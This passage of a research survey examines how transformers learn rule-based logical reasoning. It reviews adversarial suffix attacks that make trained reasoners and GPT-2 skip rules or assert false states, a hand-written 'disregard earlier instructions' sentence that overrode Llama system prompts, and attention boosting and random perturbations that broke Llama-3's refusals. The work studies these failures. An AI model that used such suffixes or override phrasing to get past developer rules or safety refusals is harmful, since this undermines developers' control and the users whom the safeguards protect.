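To create matched pairs, a program makes a nearly identical problem with the opposite answer for each original. In the crafting example with the fishing rod, F, as the query, replacing D → E with F → E leaves the number of rules and facts the same, and one rule still concludes E. But the stick now requires a fishing rod and the fishing rod requires a stick, so the player can make neither. A network that only counts rules and facts can't distinguish the two problems. In the mixed data, the correlation between the answer and the number of rules fell from 0.28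 to 0.02, but the correlation with the number of rules that conclude the query was still 0.13, down from 0.49. Vompa and Tammet warn that a network might learn to recognize the altered problems and use different shortcuts for them.

With causal attention, if the prompt lists C ∧ E → F before the recipes for string and a stick, the positions in that rule cannot attend to those recipes. Two-way attention lets every position in the problem attend to the whole problem, while the model still generates the answer from left to right.

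In joint training, the network learns to give a direct "provable" or "unprovable" answer and, separately, to write out the forward-chaining steps. The two outputs can't attend to each other, so the network can't copy the direct answer from the written proof. But they share all the weights, so anything the network learns for writing out steps is also available for direct answers.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers on problems of up to six steps. "Written" means the network writes out the steps before it answers.

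| Training | Direct, rule-priority | Direct, label-priority | Written, label-priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added measures | 87.9 | 56.8 | 81.1 |
| Matched pairs only | 55.7 | 58.2 | 94.5 |
| Joint training only | 92.6 | 66.3 | 90.4 |
| Joint training and two-way attention | 98.4 | 81.0 | 94.2 |
| All three | 98.4 | 85.7 | 97.4 |

The last two rows show why a test on familiar problems isn't enough. Direct answers score 98.4% on the rule-priority test with or without matched pairs. The difference of almost five points appears only with the other sampler.

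Averaged over all combinations of measures, joint training raised direct accuracy on label-priority problems by 18.9 percentage points, and two-way attention raised it by 8.4. Matched pairs added 7.1 points with joint training but nothing without it. The pairs doubled the amount of training data, which could have explained the gain, so Vompa and Tammet repeated the comparison with equal amounts. Over three runs, matched pairs still raised direct accuracy from 76.9% to 85.1%.

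Without joint training, matched pairs can sharply reduce accuracy. In the second row, direct accuracy on the training distribution falls from 87.9% to 55.7%. Vompa and Tammet suggest that the network had been reducing its errors entirely through shortcuts and had nothing left to learn from without them. If so, most of the original 87.9% came from statistical features. Alternatively, matched pairs may just make the correct procedure harder to find.

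Training can fail for reasons unrelated to logic. The standard recipe applied weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights, to the parameters of the normalization layers as well. When Vompa and Tammet switched it off for those parameters alone, accuracy fell to about 50% in every configuration they tried, even though the architecture's capacity was unchanged.

The written proofs also show which mistakes the networks make. Vompa and Tammet distinguish hallucinated deductions, which the premises don't support, from missed deductions, which the network should have made. Of the three properties of a correct run, a hallucinated deduction violates soundness, and a missed one corresponds to a failure of maximality. With causal attention and no matched pairs, most errors were hallucinated deductions. Two-way attention reduced both types of error, and matched pairs made the two types about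 equally common. Further training by reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct final answers and in some runs correct steps, did not meaningfully improve generalization.

### More layers and deeper proofs

With all three measures in place, Vompa and Tammet increased the number of layers from 8 to 128 while keeping the amount of training data fixed. These are the percentages of correct answers on label-priority problems with up to 30 propositions:

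| Layers | Direct, up to 6 steps | Written, up to 6 steps | Direct, 7–12 steps | Written, 7–12 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 85.7 | 97.4 | 62.7 | 87.1 |
| 16 | 96.6 | 98.7 | 60.3 | 83.5 |
| 32 | 99.6 | 99.8 | 72.0 | 92.3 |
| 64 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 81.8 | 98.3 |
| 128 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 93.2 | 98.3 |

On problems of up to six steps, the depth range used in training, the gap between direct and written answers closes with enough layers. Vompa and Tammet's strict criterion requires direct answers to come within one percentage point of written ones at every depth, and meeting it takes 48 layers. Adding attention heads or training for up to four times as long did not have the same effect. Joint training was essential here too. Without it, direct answers were 65.6% accurate with 8 layers, 53.9% with 16 and 61.6% with 32.

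The BERT construction needs eight layers for six steps, far fewer than 48. Vompa and Tammet list the gap between theory and training as an open problem.

Direct answers are still less accurate beyond the training range. A shortage of layers can't explain this, since the 128-layer network has more than enough for 12 steps. If it applied the same exact step each time, longer proofs alone would not cause more errors. Writing out the steps helps only partly. On problems with up to 60 propositions and 7 to 12 steps, the network reached 78.0% with direct answers and 83.0% with written steps. Small errors that add up could explain part of the decline. A network that gets each deduction right 99% of the time would complete only about 82% of proofs with 20 deductions.

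In a variant of the experiment, Vompa and Tammet trained a single layer that runs eight times. This is closer to the hand-built reasoner, which also uses one layer repeatedly. With a feedforward block, the repeated layer reached 95.9% on label-priority problems of up to six steps, compared with 89.1% for eight separate layers that also had feedforward blocks. Without the block, its accuracy was 85.9%. This drop is consistent with the block's role in the hand-built reasoner, where it restores a clean state after each pass, but accuracy alone doesn't show that the trained block does the same. On proofs of 7 to 12 steps, the repeated layer reached 63.4%, no better than the separate layers.

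### Encoders and decoders

Because two-way attention helps, some types of language model may be better suited to rules than others. Encoders such as BERT and RoBERTa use two-way attention, while decoders such as GPT-style models use causal attention. An encoder-decoder processes the input with an encoder and generates the output with a decoder.

Roy, M and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders*, compared all three types on problems in the style of SimpleLogic. They trained four existing models on 40,000 problems of up to 7 steps and tested them on problems of up to 11. One test set used ordinary words. Another replaced the words with strings of random characters, so a fact might read "Batman is a#d}". This keeps the logic the same but removes any help from familiar word associations.

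Besides accuracy, they report the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model scores a provable query higher than an unprovable one. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

| Model | Type | Accuracy, words | AUC, words | Accuracy, random characters | AUC, random characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Encoder | 71% | 0.76 | 61% | 0.60 |
| BART-base | Encoder-decoder | 74% | 0.62 | 55% | 0.53 |
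| Flan-T5-base | Encoder-decoder | 76% | 0.66 | 54% | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Decoder | 73% | 0.50 | 53% | 0.60 |

Roy and colleagues conclude that encoders generalize more robustly. Their strongest evidence comes from the tests with random characters, where Qwen3's performance fell to chance at a depth of three steps, Flan-T5's at four and BERT's only at seven. The overall figures support the conclusion less clearly. With ordinary words, Qwen3 was slightly more accurate than BERT, although its AUC was at chance. With random characters, Qwen3's AUC equalled BERT's and was higher than either encoder-decoder's. The models also differ in size and earlier training, so attention is only one possible cause of the differences. Vompa and Tammet made a better-controlled comparison by changing only the attention pattern within one architecture, and their results also favour access to the whole problem.

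Written reasoning can outweigh the disadvantage of a decoder. GPT-5, a 2025 model that reasons at length before it answers, solved every problem in both of Roy and colleagues' test sets without further training. Claude Opus 4.1, another reasoning model, scored 93% with ordinary words but only about 65% with random characters. On Vompa and Tammet's own problems, open models with about 30 billion parameters scored close to chance on label-priority problems of two or more steps when they answered without writing out their reasoning. Qwen3-30B stayed above 90% when it wrote its reasoning out.

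### Traces of the procedure inside the network

Accuracy on new distributions is indirect evidence about the procedure a network uses. Vompa and Tammet also looked for that procedure in the hidden vectors. They rotated each layer's vectors to line up with the last layer's, then applied the network's own output weights. This method shows at which layer the answer becomes readable and doesn't require training a new classifier.

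In the eight-layer network, how early the answer became readable depended on the number of conditions per rule. With one condition, it took about log₂ δ layers for a proof of δ steps. That is too few for forward chaining at one step per layer, but it is consistent with combining rules, for example turning A → B and B → C into A → C. With three conditions, it took about δ layers, as forward chaining would require. The network may therefore mix the two methods, combining rules where their form allows it.

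The timing also depended on the sampler. When the version with one repeated layer solved six-step problems, the answer was readable before the sixth repetition with rule-priority sampling, but only from the sixth onwards with label-priority sampling. Vompa and Tammet interpret the early answers as a sign of shortcuts. So the same weights may follow something close to forward chaining on one set of problems and bypass it on another.

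In networks with more layers, the provability of intermediate propositions also became easier to read across the problem text, as one would expect if the network kept a distributed version of the proof state. But being able to read the proof state doesn't show that the network uses it. Vompa and Tammet call their account an interpretation, and cite a result that sufficiently flexible methods can map any neural network to any algorithm, even if the network can't solve the task.

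Roy and colleagues treated the hidden vectors at successive reasoning steps as points on a path and compared how the path bends at different depths. BERT's paths were the most similar across depths 6 to 11 and Qwen3's the least, which they interpret as evidence that BERT repeats a consistent update. But a consistent update isn't necessarily correct, and with random characters BERT's accuracy was already no better than chance at depth 7.

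Neither analysis identifies the attention heads that check a rule's conditions or the part of the network that adds its conclusion. Identifying them would require an intervention, such as altering the internal value for "the player has string" and checking whether the fishing rod disappears while the stick remains.

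## Do the same attacks work on small trained transformers?

Fact amnesia and rule suppression also work on small trained transformers, but only if the attacker repeats the harmful row. The derived form of state coercion does not work. Xue and colleagues tested all three attacks on their trained one-layer reasoners, with n = 16 to 64 propositions and an embedding dimension of 2n. In the training task, the fact A leads to B, C and D, then to E and F, and finally to G.

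The amnesia attack is meant to remove A from the reasoner's state after the first step. By then A has triggered its three rules, so the other propositions should still be derived as usual. The suppression attack targets the rule C ∧ D → F. If it works, F never appears, and neither does G, which depends on F. For coercion, the target is a random state with three propositions on average. An attempt counts as a success only if the next three states match the intended ones in every digit, which for 64 propositions means 192 digits.

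### What layer normalization does to a harmful row

The suffixes do not work on the trained reasoners as written in the theorems. Xue and colleagues attribute this to layer normalization shrinking the large value κ. Their trained reasoners use layer normalization, while the hand-built one does not.

A calculation for n = 64 shows how completely it does so. The amnesia row (**0**, −κA) has one entry of −κ and 127 zeros. Normalization turns −κ into −√127, or about −11.3, and every zero into about 0.09, whatever κ is. The row that states the fact A becomes the exact mirror image, with one entry of 11.3 and the rest at −0.09. One harmful row can therefore retract only one statement of the fact, and the attacked input states A twice, once in the prompt and once in the last row. (The calculation assumes that normalization acts directly on the row. A learned linear map in front of it would change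 the numbers, but κ would still drop out.)

Repeating the row avoids this limit because normalization treats each row separately and the copies add up. With repetition, Xue and colleagues report high success rates for the amnesia and suppression attacks on 16,384 samples.

Their explanation fits suppression less well. The published suppression row, (α, −β), contains no κ to shrink. After normalization, its entry for F is about −6.6 and the targeted rule's is about 6.5, so a single copy should still cancel the rule if both rows get the same attention. But a trained attention head may give the suppression row less attention, and extra copies could make up the difference. The explanation does fit an earlier version of the appendix, where the repeated row has an empty conclusion and can only work by attracting attention.

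### Why more copies can lower the success rate

The success rate doesn't rise steadily with the number of copies. DebugML reports diminishing returns from stronger attacks. Xue and colleagues attribute the dips to their strict measure of success, which they compare with a laxer one that counts any incorrect output.

The hand-built layer shows how the two measures can come apart. In the crafting example with μ = 8, suppose the attacker adds copies of (**0**, −A) to remove the sheep, then restates the facts. The formula from the construction gives these values for the first pass:

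| Copies | A (sheep) | B (wool) | Next state | Strict measure | Lax measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.60 | 1.60 | {A, B, D, E} | Failure | Failure |
| 3 | −0.14 | 1.14 | {B, D, E} | Success | Success |
| 20 | −5.00 | 0.33 | {D} | Failure | Success |

With 20 copies, the suffix takes so much attention that the layer also misses the wool and the stick. This input also exceeds the 12 rows for which μ = 8 guarantees correct results. The resulting state omits the sheep, as intended, but no longer matches the target. A trained reasoner has different weights but also uses softmax attention, so too many copies could cause similar errors.

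Strict success is better evidence for the theory because it shows that the attack controlled the reasoner, while lax success shows only disruption. A reasoner merely confused by an unfamiliar input would be unlikely to drop A and get all the other digits right three times in a row.

### Coercion takes over the output but misses the target

To test coercion, Xue and colleagues combined each of 1,024 suffixes with 512 different prompts. The reasoner did not produce the target state, however often they repeated the harmful row. But with more copies, the same suffix led to increasingly similar outputs across prompts, which they measured by the variance of the first predicted state. The suffix therefore reduced the influence of the prompt without giving the attacker control over the result. (The appendix prints the repeated coercion suffix without the final fact row. This is probably a misprint,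 since the run would then not start from the original facts.)

Normalization may be part of the reason. The coercion row has an entry of κ or −κ for every proposition, mostly −κ. For n = 64 and a target of three propositions, normalization changes the target's entries to about 2.7 and the conclusion's other entries to about −1.0. It also raises all 64 entries in the condition half from 0 to about 0.83. In the hand-built layer, the row always applies because its condition is empty. A trained head that checks conditions in a similar way could treat the normalized row as a rule with many unmet conditions. The amnesia row doesn't have this problem because its condition half stays close to zero.

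This can't be the full explanation, since the converging outputs show that repeated coercion rows do gain influence. A search for better rows also finds some that work, so the failure doesn't mean that the trained reasoners resist coercion in general.

### Attacks found by optimization

Instead of deriving the suffix, Xue and colleagues also let an optimization procedure find it. They fixed a sequence of wrong states and adjusted the entries of the added rows to bring the reasoner's predictions closer to that sequence. The reasoner's own weights stayed the same. Two added rows were enough to control three steps:

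| Propositions | Amnesia | Suppression | Coercion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| 32 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 48 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.76 |

Coercion is the hardest of these tasks because the attacker can prescribe any sequence of states, even one unrelated to the rules. The other attacks leave most of the derivation intact.

Xue and colleagues then checked whether the optimized rows resemble the derived ones. For amnesia, the theory predicts large entries at the targeted fact. With 64 propositions, those entries have an average size of 0.77, compared with 0.11 elsewhere, and the other three settings show similar ratios. This supports the theory, although the derived attack also needs the entries to be negative, and average sizes don't reveal the sign. (An appendix table in one version of the paper gives 0.01 to 0.04 for the targeted entries, which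 would contradict its own caption. Xue and colleagues revised the paper four times between June 2024 and February 2025, and the published table has the larger values.)

For coercion, the match is weaker than it looks. At n = 64, the suffix entries have an average size of 3.89 and the prompt entries only 0.05, but about 95% of the prompt entries are 0 and the rest are 1, so a suffix entry is typically about four times as large as a 1 in the prompt. Even this difference may be a by-product of the search. In a one-layer network that normalizes its input, the length of any row but the last has no effect on the prediction, so the gradient is perpendicular to the row and each optimization step tends to make the row longer.

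### Lost attention or a cancelled sum?

For rule suppression, Xue and colleagues found that the attention the targeted rule receives falls from 0.29 to 0.16 at n = 64. They conclude that the optimized attacks work by suppressing attention to the rule. The derived row works differently in the hand-built layer, where the rule keeps as much weight as the harmful row and the two conclusions cancel.

But cancellation also lowers attention to the rule, because any added row with a high score takes some of it. If two added rows each score as high as a rule with weight w, the rule's weight falls to w/(1 + 2w). The last column applies this formula to the weights measured without an attack.

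| Propositions | No attack | Under attack | Expected from two equally scored rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| 32 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| 48 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 64 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.18 |

Except at n = 16, the measured drop is close to what a cancelling row and a restated fact row would cause just by being present. A weight of 0.16 may also be enough for the rule to take effect. When C ∧ D → F first applies in this task, seven rows have satisfied conditions, so the hand-built layer would give the rule a weight of about 0.14 and still derive F.

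The attention figures are therefore compatible with both mechanisms. To tell them apart, one could hold the attention weights at their attacked values and zero out the content that the added rows contribute. If F returned, cancellation would be responsible, whereas its continued absence would show that the loss of attention is enough to suppress the rule.

### Attacks that stay within valid English

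The attacks so far use rows that don't correspond to any rule or fact. Gaskell, Miao and colleagues (2022), in *Logically Consistent Adversarial Attacks for Soft Theorem Provers*, asked whether trained models also fail on edited problems that remain proper rule sets. They attacked RoBERTa models trained on Clark and colleagues' English rule problems. The largest model got 99.3% of the original problems right.

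Editing a logic problem can change its correct answer. If a rule mentions smart people, replacing "Mark is smart" with "Mark is intelligent" may break the proof, in which case a model is right to change its answer. Gaskell and colleagues measured this effect for two standard synonym-swapping attacks. The attacks appeared to succeed 81% and 84% of the time, but these rates fell to 22% and 10% after the researchers corrected for changed answers.

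Their own attack, LAVA, makes only edits whose logical effect a program can compute. It can negate the query, delete sentences, or replace a fact with a rule that concludes it from other facts. In the crafting example, it could replace "I have a log" with "if I have a sheep, then I have a log". The player still gets the log, but the proof is one step longer. LAVA makes each edit both in the English text and in the logic program behind it, and a symbolic solver then works out the new correct answer. A second neural network learns by trial and error which edits to choose. It needs the target model's output probabilities but not its weights.

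LAVA made the largest model give a wrong answer in 28.6% of attempts, while random edits of the same kinds did so in 10.4%. The rate rose to nearly one half when the attacker could generate 16 versions and keep the best. The rate also grew with the number of sentences in the proof, from 19.3% for one sentence to 47.4% for three or more. Over 80% of the successful attacks on one RoBERTa model also worked on another, so the weaknesses are not specific to one training run.

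The errors suggest that the models had learned something other than the rules. They often accepted a query as true when it only appeared in a rule's condition, such as "Dave is big" in "If Fiona is round and Dave is big then …". When LAVA deleted a fact at the far end of a long proof, they often still accepted the conclusion, even though it no longer followed. Gaskell and colleagues suspect that the models search backwards from the query and stop too early, though they think shortcuts play only a minor role.

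They then trained each model further on both the original and the edited problems. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after.

| Model | Edited, before | Edited, after | Original, before | Original, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 71.4 | 96.9 | 99.3 | 99.7 |
| RoBERTa-base | 69.9 | 94.9 | 97.9 | 98.6 |
| DistilRoBERTa | 47.5 | 85.4 | 75.7 | 89.1 |

Retraining fixed most of the errors without harming performance on the original problems. But the edited problems came from an attacker trained against the old model. A harder test would be to train a new attacker against the retrained model, because that attacker might find other weaknesses.

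These 2022 results are about models that are small and old by current standards. More recent work applies related tests to large language models, often in systems that leave the deduction to a solver. *Are LLMs Stable Formal Logic Translators in Logical Reasoning* (2025), the closest to a successor, keeps the logic of a problem fixed and varies the wording to test whether a language model still translates the text into the right formulas. *Robustness of Neurosymbolic Reasoners on First-Order Logic Problems* (2025) changes the assumptions while keeping the required reasoning the same, and compares a language model alone with one that passes its translation to a solver. Nair, Lipka and Daly (2026), in *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules*, report that combining a language model with a solver is accurate and robust under input perturbations when the rules are written policies, such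 as baggage allowances. A solver prevents errors in applying the rules, but a misleading text can still make the language model extract the wrong facts.

### Attention, training data or free vectors

Softmax attention explains the trained reasoners' failures when an attack draws attention away from other rows, but amnesia can occur without this effect. Even with average-hard attention, the harmful row would tie with the applicable rules, and its negative entry would still count towards the average. Training the same reasoner with sigmoid attention would test this, because each row's weight would then not depend on the other rows. Attacks that work by taking attention away should fail, while those that cancel a sum should still succeed.

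The training data is another possible cause. During training, inputs had at most 35 rows and no negative entries, so the reasoners never had to learn to handle a hostile suffix. As a simple control, one could append harmless rows, such as repeated copies of the facts, to measure how many errors the extra length causes by itself. One could also train the reasoners on hostile suffixes, with the original states as the correct answers, and then search for new attacks. For a fair test, the network should have a feedforward block before its attention head. Without one, it cannot remove negative entries before adding the rows up, whatever its training data contains.

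The attacker's freedom to write any vector also matters. LAVA shows that trained models can fail even when the attacker lacks this freedom, but its targets read English and answer in one pass, so its success rates don't carry over to reasoners that receive rows of 0s and 1s. The most informative experiment would repeat the two-row search on the same trained reasoners, but allow only 0s and 1s in the added rows. A program would compute the correct states for the enlarged rule set. Because Horn logic is monotonic, any loss of A or F would be an inference error, which the hand-built weights never make within their length limit. Such errors would show that the trained reasoners had not learned to apply the rules reliably. If the reasoners passed the test, the success rates near 1.00 would mainly reflect the attacker's freedom to write vectors that no rule or fact can produce.

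## Do language models break rules for the same reason?

Language models also skip rules and draw unsupported conclusions when someone appends certain text to a prompt. It is harder to tell whether they fail the same way as the hand-built reasoner, because a language model has no single row that holds a given rule. Xue and colleagues therefore looked for signs that their theory predicts, such as certain words in the added text and low attention on the ignored rule. They describe the link between the theory and language models as "only correlational". Later work by some of the same researchers changed the attention directly and measured how well the models followed rules.

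### Attacks on a model that writes out recipes

The main experiment uses GPT-2 and recipes from Minecraft. Each prompt lists recipes and starting items in English. The model continues with sentences such as "I have Sheep, and so I can create Wool", and ends by stating that it can't create anything else. Xue and colleagues built three data sets, with derivations of at most one, three and five steps, and trained a separate copy of GPT-2 on 65,536 prompts from each. All three copies were more than 85% accurate on new prompts.

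The attacks use an adapted version of Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an automated method for finding jailbreaks, or inputs that bypass a language model's safeguards. The method uses the model's weights to search for a suffix that makes a chosen response more likely. The suffix consists of tokens, so the attacker can't write arbitrary vectors, which was possible in the experiments on small reasoners.

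In the crafting example, rule suppression might target the recipe that turns wool into string. If the attack works, the output leaves out the string and the fishing rod but still includes the wool and the stick. Fact amnesia might target the wool, so that the output leaves out the step that creates wool but still uses it to make string. For state coercion, the model has to begin its answer by creating gray dye from string, a recipe that doesn't exist in the game.

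The table shows the percentage of successful attacks, with 100 samples of each type. Under the lax measure, an attack succeeds if the targeted steps are missing from the output. Under the strict measure, the rest of the output must also be as expected.

| Longest derivation | Amnesia, strict | Amnesia, lax | Suppression, strict | Suppression, lax | Coercion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | – | – | 29 | 46 | 100 |
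| 3 steps | 14 | 37 | 23 | 33 | 100 |
| 5 steps | 21 | 45 | 11 | 21 | 100 |

The lax rates count outputs in which the model also invents recipes, such as making a sheep out of brick. They are also harder to interpret because the models sometimes make mistakes without an attack. With an accuracy just above 85%, they may make errors on almost 15% of ordinary prompts, and some of those errors may be missing steps. One could measure this background rate by adding random text of the same length as the attack.

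The name "fact amnesia" fits these outputs only loosely. In the hand-built reasoner, a known proposition disappears from the state. GPT-2 can't erase a sentence it has already written, and in a successful attack it never writes that it can create wool. If we treat the output as a sequence of proof states, it breaks maximality because an applicable rule never takes effect. The attack therefore tests whether a suffix can make the model omit an intermediate step, which differs slightly from the failure the theory describes.

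### Why coercion is easiest on GPT-2

Coercion was the least successful attack on the small reasoners, but it always succeeded on GPT-2. The two experiments used very different tasks, so this reversal may not be evidence against a shared mechanism.

An attack on the small reasoners succeeded only if the model produced three prescribed states in a row, with every digit correct. An attack on GPT-2 only had to make the model begin its answer with one fixed sentence, whatever it wrote afterwards, and the search is designed to make that sentence more likely.

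Suppression and amnesia attacks on GPT-2 were harder than coercion. Xue and colleagues looked for suffixes that worked on several prompts at once, whereas each coercion suffix had to work on only one. For these two attacks, they also checked the whole answer for steps that should be present or absent. When a coercion attempt failed, they tried again with a longer suffix.

The perfect score therefore shows that the search can reliably make this model start with a chosen false statement, but not that the attacker controls the model's proof state. The ranking of the three attacks is also weak evidence of whether GPT-2 works like the hand-built layer.

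### Words that the theory predicts

In the theoretical attacks, the harmful row has large entries for the propositions the attacker wants to change, so Xue and colleagues expected the corresponding words to appear in the suffixes for GPT-2. For the gray-dye attack, these words are "string", "gray" and "dye". On average, successful coercion suffixes contained 53% to 57% of the expected tokens, and successful amnesia suffixes 66% to 67%.

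They consider this significant because GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so a random search would be unlikely to find so many of the right ones. But they searched only tokens that occur in the crafting data. This makes chance matches more likely than they would be with the full vocabulary, though probably still much rarer than the matches they found.

They then replaced the expected words in each suffix with "and". The success rate of coercion fell from 100% to between 2% and 10%. For amnesia, the new rates of 25% and 22% are no lower than the original 14% and 21%, so the comparison only makes sense if the new rates cover only suffixes that had worked before, with a starting point of 100%. The overlap is also defined over successful attacks only, which supports this reading.

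The replacements show that the suffixes depend on these words. However, an optimized suffix might stop working after any change of that size. To rule this out, one would also have to replace the same number of other words.

The overlap also has a simpler explanation. Language models tend to repeat words from their input, so a search for text that makes "gray dye" more likely would be expected to include those words. For coercion, this broadly agrees with the theory, since the harmful row also adds evidence for the target. The match is less clear for amnesia, because the derived row has a large negative entry for the fact it removes, whereas Xue and colleagues compare using a word to a large positive entry. By that comparison, an attack meant to make the model forget wool should avoid the word "wool". The search probably includes it because the chosen response begins with a step that uses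 wool.

### Attention on the ignored rule

For rule suppression, Xue and colleagues compared the attention that the targeted rule received with and without the suffix, using 100 successful attacks and all 12 layers of GPT-2. The table gives their results for six layers.

| Longest derivation | Suffix | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 | Layer 7 | Layer 8 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | No | 0.58 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.57 |
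| 1 step | Yes | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 3 steps | No | 0.69 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| 3 steps | Yes | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| 5 steps | No | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.36 |
| 5 steps | Yes | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.17 |

The drop is largest in layers 6 to 8. Xue and colleagues note that further experiments would have to confirm what these layers do.

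Each number is a maximum, not an average. For each layer, Xue and colleagues took the highest weight that any head gave to any token of the rule while the model generated up to 256 tokens. For a rule of ten tokens, that is the largest of up to 30,720 weights (12 heads × 10 rule tokens × 256 generated tokens). A value near 1 means that one head concentrated on one token of the rule at least once.

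Softmax gives every added token some attention, so any suffix could lower these numbers, but this dilution is unlikely to explain the whole drop. To lower a single head's weight from 1.00 to 0.29, the added text would have to take 71% of that head's attention. Harmless text would rarely take that much if the head scores the rule far above everything else.

More seriously, low attention may result from the omission rather than cause it. Without an attack, the model eventually writes that it can create string from wool. We would expect some head to attend strongly to the recipe then, because the model gets the word "string" from it. In a successful attack, the model never writes this sentence, so this peak in attention never occurs. The maximum would therefore be lower even if the suffix had cancelled the rule's effect without reducing attention to it.

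Measuring attention at one fixed point, just before the two outputs diverge, would avoid this problem. Including failed attacks would also help, because if attention falls just as much when the model still applies the rule, the drop can't explain the omission.

DebugML nevertheless presents the results under the heading "Real Jailbreaks Mirror Theory-based Ones", but the paper warns against drawing definitive conclusions about large models from the small-model theory.

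### Llama and a request to disregard the rules

Xue and colleagues also studied two larger models from Meta, Llama-2 with 7 billion parameters and Llama-3 with 8 billion. They didn't train these on recipes because that would have taken too much computing power. Instead, they wrote 15 test questions, five each about sweet potatoes, cats and snow. In the system prompt, which contains the developer's instructions, they told the model to respond to any question on the given topic with a fixed sentence, such as "I cannot comment on cats". They chose harmless topics to keep the models' safety training from influencing the results.

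The automated search failed on four of the five items they tried it on. A hand-written sentence telling the model to disregard its earlier instructions worked on all 15, so the attention results for the Llama models come from prompts containing this sentence.

In both models, the ignored rule received less attention in most layers. In layer 16 of Llama-3, for example, the maximum attention fell from 0.98 to 0.44. The same problem arises as with GPT-2, because a model has to copy the fixed sentence from the prompt only when it obeys the rule.

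The Llama-2 figures also show that high attention to a rule doesn't guarantee that the model follows it. In layer 17, the maximum fell only from 0.99 to 0.80, so a head still concentrated on a token of the rule at some point, yet the model didn't follow it.

The hand-written sentence also differs from the harmful rows in the theory because it has an ordinary meaning. In everyday English, a later instruction can withdraw an earlier one, but Horn logic has no such operation. A model that treats the user's sentence as a valid instruction may reason correctly from there. Its mistake would be to let the user overrule the developer, and the hand-built reasoner can't represent that kind of authority. The 15 items therefore can't distinguish a model that fails to apply a rule from one that favours the latest instruction.

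### Reading the proof state during an attack

Another test uses the linear classifiers that recover proof states from GPT-2's embeddings. Xue and colleagues trained them on 1,024 or 2,048 prompts, depending on the number of propositions, and then applied them to prompts with a hostile suffix. The classifiers had difficulty recovering the correct state and tended to find the state the attacker was trying to produce.

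The theory predicts this result if the suffix changes the model's internal proof state and the output follows from that state. But the classifiers use the embedding of the last token after the model has finished writing, when its output already lists the items it can supposedly create. A classifier that only detected this list would also give the attacker's version after a successful attack.

Applying the classifiers before the model writes its first step would distinguish between the two explanations. If the stick were missing from the recovered state at that point, even though the player has a log, the suffix would have affected the inference before it affected the text. A stronger test would add the stick back into the embedding and check whether the model then writes the missing steps.

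### Changing attention directly

If a loss of attention makes models ignore instructions, increasing attention to the instructions should make models follow them more often. Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025) tested this with InstaBoost in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*. InstaBoost adds a constant B to the attention scores of all instruction tokens, in every head and layer, before softmax. This multiplies the exponential of each of those scores by M = e^B. Khare and Wong also co-wrote the original paper with Xue.

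The effect is easy to calculate for the hand-built layer. Take the amnesia attack from the crafting example, with μ = 8 and κ = 3. Five rows score 0: two rules and the original facts, which belong to the prompt, and the harmful row and the restated facts, which belong to the suffix. Boosting the prompt by a factor M changes the value for the sheep to

1 + 8 (M + 1 − κ) / (3M + 2)

Without a boost, M is 1 and the value is −0.60, so the player loses the sheep. With M = 3, the value is 1.73 and the sheep stays. The attacker then needs a κ of about 4.92 instead of 2.42 to remove it. Guardieiro and colleagues prove more generally that the required strength grows roughly in proportion to the denominator, which rises here from 5 to 11.

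Too large a boost causes a different error. Suppose the added text contains, instead of the harmful row, a harmless recipe for making a boat out of a log. The boat gets a value of 8/(3M + 2), which is 0.73 for M = 3 but only 0.31 for M = 8. The layer rounds 0.31 to 0 and does not apply a recipe it should have used.

Guardieiro and colleagues first tried the method on the kind of small trained reasoner that Xue and colleagues had attacked. With a larger B, an attacker had to repeat the harmful row more times to cause amnesia or suppression. In coercion, repeating the row makes the outputs for different prompts converge, and a larger B slowed this convergence. Without an attack, accuracy fell only from 99.6% to 99.3% at B = 2.5.

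They then tested Llama-3 on 15 tasks, with instructions such as to express a particular emotion or adopt a persona. They compared InstaBoost with two earlier methods, PASTA and SpotLight. In selected heads, PASTA reduces attention to everything outside the instruction. SpotLight guarantees the instruction a minimum share of attention in every head. The table shows the percentage of outputs that met the task's goal.

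| Task type | Instruction alone | InstaBoost | PASTA | SpotLight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | 86.0 | 92.5 | 88.5 | 79.0 |
| Emotion | 69.3 | 88.0 | 82.3 | 92.7 |
| Jailbreak | 0.0 | 59.4 | 0.0 | 2.5 |
| Question answering | 62.5 | 62.5 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Toxicity | 64.0 | 62.0 | 58.0 | 58.0 |

The results for emotion are good evidence that attention to an instruction affects whether a model follows it, because the researchers changed the attention without changing the wording or the weights. But InstaBoost made no difference to question answering, and it slightly lowered the toxicity score, though by well within the margin of error. PASTA and SpotLight lowered the scores on both tasks, and SpotLight also made the model worse at keeping to a persona.

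SpotLight's outputs show that extra attention to part of a prompt can make a model ignore the rest. At a high setting, a model told to define art in a sad tone wrote only about its sadness and never mentioned art. This resembles the missing boat in the hand-built layer, where the boosted rows leave too little weight for the rest of the input.

In the jailbreak row, success means that the model answers a request it would normally refuse, so the boosted instruction works against the model's safety training. Boosting the instruction raised the success rate from 0% to 59.4%, but adding a random vector to the model's internal state succeeded in 82.5% of cases. Refusals in this model evidently break down under many kinds of disturbance, so this result is weak evidence for a specific role of attention.

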